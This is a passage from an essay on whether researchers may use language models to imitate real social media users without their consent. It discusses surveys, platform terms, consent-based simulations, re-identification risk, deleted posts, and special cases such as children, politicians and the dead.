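More recent surveys have asked about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports answers collected in 2025 from 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI, mostly in Europe. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* reports a 2025 survey of Americans that covered the use of people's voices and faces, and *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results* covered realistic images. First Insight, which sells customer-feedback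 tools to retailers, asked shoppers about digital twins of themselves, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *First Insight releases research on how consumers perceive rising use* (2025).

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin | Companies training AI on public data without explicit consent | 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners against |
| Boston University | Protection against deepfakes that use a voice and face without permission | 84% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats in favour |
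| *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results* | Letting AI tools make realistic images of public figures | 63% against, 18% in favour |
| Retail Technology Innovation Hub | Brands modelling shoppers, or profiting from the models, without consent | 58% would stop recommending the brand or warn others |

None of these surveys asked whether it is acceptable to have a model write new posts in another person's voice. Loakman and Lin discuss their question largely in terms of copyright, so some respondents may have been thinking of novelists rather than their own posts. They also recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their sample may not be typical. First Insight has a commercial interest in finding that shoppers would rather answer questions than be simulated by a brand. Phrases such as "without permission" also encourage disapproval, and people might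 have answered differently if the surveys had mentioned satire or medical research.

People seem more relaxed when they control the imitation. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes interviews with paid survey-takers about digital twins that could do some of their work. One said the "only concern" was whether the model could truly represent them. In *Social Media Clones* (2025), Liu, Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users about AI versions of themselves. Most didn't mention the risk of a clone revealing too much, because they assumed they would decide what it knew. They worried more about authenticity, and some feared that a clone would post opinions they didn't hold.

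In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) asked 12 people in Britain about future uses of models they had helped make of themselves. Most said they would give general consent, but would then want to hear about each specific use and be able to opt out. Twelve volunteers can't represent the public, but their answer is more useful than a yes or no because it describes an arrangement researchers could try.

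### What a platform's terms permit

People who join a platform typically let the company store and display their posts, and often let it train models on them. The company can then let researchers download the posts. A researcher who follows the terms has the company's permission, which matters because the company could otherwise block or sue the researcher.

The user didn't give that permission. They agreed to the company's terms, probably without reading them, and couldn't accept some and refuse others. X's terms, for example, allow it to train its Grok model on public posts, but it would be a stretch to read them as every user's consent to let a university write posts in their name. People mentioned in the posts may never have accepted any terms. Posting doesn't count as consent under the GDPR either, as explained earlier.

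Companies can also change their terms after people have posted. One user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, objected that services "keep quietly changing their terms" to use people's data. Users can't change the terms themselves. *Clones in the Machine* (2025) describes a popular disclaimer that users posted to try to control what Meta did with their data. Meta confirmed that the disclaimer had no legal effect.

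Bluesky makes public posts easy to collect, but that does not mean its users agree to every use of them. When a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of a million public posts in November 2024, users objected and the employee soon withdrew it. In March 2025 Bluesky proposed a setting that would let users signal whether they accept uses such as AI training. This signal would be better evidence of a person's wishes than the platform's terms, although someone might accept training and still refuse imitation.

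Bonagiri and colleagues would ask for separate permissions to collect someone's data, model them, simulate them and share the results. *Clones in the Machine* proposes "dynamic consent", which lets people revise their choices as the uses change. Both ideas suit a study with a few hundred participants, but a general consent setting on the platform is more realistic for a dataset of millions of posts.

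### The realism dilemma

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* argues that researchers must imitate real people to show that findings from a simulated social network hold on a real one.

The argument is that a simulation's findings apply to the world only if the simulation is realistic, and that to prove it is, researchers have to compare its output with what particular people wrote. Invented users can't provide this proof because they have no real posts to compare. If researchers do use real data to prove that their invented users are realistic, they again have something close to replicas of real users.

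The team collected posts by American and German members of parliament from the first half of 2023, along with replies from ordinary users, and trained a small Llama model on the most active accounts. For English replies, a score for overlap with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.019 with prompting alone to 0.239 after training. For German replies, it rose only from 0.005 to 0.021. The extra realism came from training on people's own words, a use they hadn't agreed to.

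The team promises in one part of the paper to release its datasets, but says in the ethics section that it has decided not to publish the data or the models of individual users. Withholding them is safer, but makes the results harder for others to check.

The first three steps are persuasive for claims about how individuals behave, but the last goes too far. A set of invented users can be as varied and as angry as the members of a real forum without reproducing any of them. Researchers can also test a replica of a real person without releasing it. They could build it privately, compare it with the person's real posts, publish the score and delete the replica. This would largely prevent readers from mistaking the replica's posts for the person's own, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the researchers should have asked the person first.

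### Asking people first

The best way to avoid this problem is to model people who have consented. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans and interviewed each for two hours. They built a model of each person from the transcript and had it answer a standard social survey. The models matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The researchers could measure this only because participants had agreed to answer the same questions twice. The researchers also restricted access to the individual models.

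The same approach can work for social media. *SimSpark* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating social-media behaviour, recruited 20 users who agreed to share their social-media information, paid them $10 each and let them withdraw. It also asked them why they had posted or replied as they did, which nobody can learn by scraping.

Volunteers may differ from the people a researcher wants to study, though. Someone who studies harassment will struggle to recruit harassers. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* recommends using a simulation only in the setting where researchers have tested it, so success with volunteers wouldn't show that it works for harassers.

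Consent can make an imitation fairer to the person without making it accurate, and volunteers can approve a poor likeness. Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly agreed that their models represented them well. When Fell gave the people and the models new questions about household energy, some pairs agreed on nearly everything and one disagreed on nearly everything. The models never answered "neither", although people sometimes did. Fell argues that helping to build a model leads people to trust it too much. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes a larger project in which models of survey participants also matched them only modestly, partly because the models relied on stereotypes.

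### Checking only the totals

Rahimzadeh and colleagues generated Synthia, a collection of life stories, from Bluesky posts. They compared the simulated population's answers with the results of real American surveys, but did not check whether the answers generated from any life story matched those its source author would give. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the main set of stories averaged 0.35 on one survey and 0.38 on another. A benchmark based on real respondents scored 0.06 and 0.08.

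A model can predict a total correctly and still be wrong about individuals. If 50 out of 100 people support a policy and the model gets all 100 people wrong, it still predicts 50 supporters. That might not matter to a pollster, but it would ruin a study of who persuades whom.

Checking totals doesn't solve the consent problem either, because each Synthia life story is still based on one real user's posts. Besides removing contact details and limiting the licence to research, the team left out protected and deleted accounts, used software to remove names and addresses, replaced usernames with random codes and blurred the times of posts. It also promises to remove data if privacy concerns arise. These safeguards are better than many projects offer, but they mainly make people harder to identify, and none involves asking users whether they want a model to write their life stories.

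The promised removal is also hard to request. The team sampled about 3,000 users from 650,000, and few of those sampled are likely to know they were included. Anyone who suspected it would have to recognise themselves among thousands of stories with no usernames.

Synthia also keeps the record of who follows whom, which could undo some of the protection. An attacker could look for the same pattern of connections in Bluesky's public follower lists. In 2009, Narayanan and Shmatikov used only such patterns to re-identify a third of the people who had accounts on both Twitter and the photo site Flickr, with an error rate of 12%. The risk for Synthia may be smaller, since it contains only a sample of the network, but random codes alone don't remove it.

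Researchers could make better use of totals by inventing users from general descriptions and comparing them, as a group, with survey results. This would avoid imitating any real person, though the simulation might be less realistic.

### Deleted posts

Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya tried to reopen samples of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election that they had collected in 2019 and 2020. Only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, and about 4% came from accounts their owners had made private or deactivated. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind the remaining 20%. Election tweets probably disappear faster than most tweets.

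One proposal is to treat a deleted or newly private post as an implied opt-out. This is a sensible default for ordinary users, whose reasons a researcher can't know. A suspension is different because the platform made that choice, not the user. The public also has an interest in keeping a record of what powerful people said, so a minister who deletes an embarrassing promise has a weaker claim to opt out.

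When someone deletes a tweet, it can no longer be retrieved through a dataset of tweet IDs, but a synthetic copy of it remains. Someone could delete a post about their divorce and never learn that a paraphrase of it is still in a hundred copies of a dataset. Before release, researchers can check whether each source post is still public and remove the rows whose sources are gone. They need a private record of which posts produced which rows, and they have to store it securely because it would identify people.

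### Children, bystanders and people in the news

Many platforms accept users from the age of 13, but a 13-year-old who clicks "agree" hasn't made a considered decision about whether adults may imitate them. Studies that recruit children usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Researchers who scrape posts may not know which writers are children, and using a model to guess everyone's age would mean profiling the adults too. Researchers can at least avoid forums for teenagers and drop accounts that state an age under 18.

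Even an adult who agrees to be imitated can't consent for other people. Fell's participants added their caring responsibilities and other family details to the descriptions of themselves. A volunteer's post about a sister's illness would also reveal the sister's health. Researchers can ask volunteers to leave out such details, or can remove the details before building the model.

People who are in the news against their will have the strongest objection to being imitated, because many of them never posted anything. A newspaper may have good reason to report a man's arrest without asking his wife. That reason justifies reporting what happened, including her part in it if she had one, but it doesn't justify using a model to guess what she would say about her marriage.

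### Politicians and the dead

Politicians have the weakest objection to being imitated, at least on their public positions, for the same reasons that it is acceptable to satirise them. But the more realistic an imitation is, the less it resembles satire. British participants in the Question Time experiment described earlier rated invented answers as more authentic than the real ones, so a realistic imitation needs a clear label even when the target is a minister. A politician's public role also doesn't justify inventing posts about their private life, such as a child's illness.

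Imitating only politicians doesn't resolve the realism dilemma for everyone else. In the study of X, the trained model's score on politicians' English posts was about a third of its score on ordinary users' replies, while in German the two scores were close. Success in imitating one group is therefore weak evidence of success with the other. The people who reply to politicians are mostly private individuals, and in the English data their replies outnumbered politicians' posts by 19 to one before filtering.

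Dead people can't object to being imitated or change their minds about it. In a survey experiment described by Neuroscience News, participants found a plan to digitally recreate a dead woman much more acceptable if she had consented. According to De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, 59% of respondents didn't want anyone to recreate them, and around 40% thought digital resurrection was unacceptable even with consent. The survey was about recreating a whole person, and people might mind a few synthetic posts less.

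*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) discusses digital versions of Holocaust witnesses and asks whether anyone can truly consent to such a copy, and whether they could later withdraw. A survivor who agreed to preserve recorded testimony may not have agreed to let a model compose new answers. The problem is easier to miss in ordinary datasets, where dead users' accounts often stay online and a filter for deleted accounts won't catch them. Relatives can't consent in quite the way the person could have, but they may know what the person wanted.

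### The nurse example

The nurse posted nothing, so we can't infer consent from public speech. The reporter chose to publish the article, and the newspaper's permission would cover its text but not new text in the nurse's voice. The researcher could ask the nurse, but someone waiting to learn whether they will keep their job may not feel free to refuse a university, or may agree and regret it. The researcher would do better to recruit health workers whose suspensions ended years ago, let them choose what to share about themselves, and show them the generated posts before anyone else sees them.
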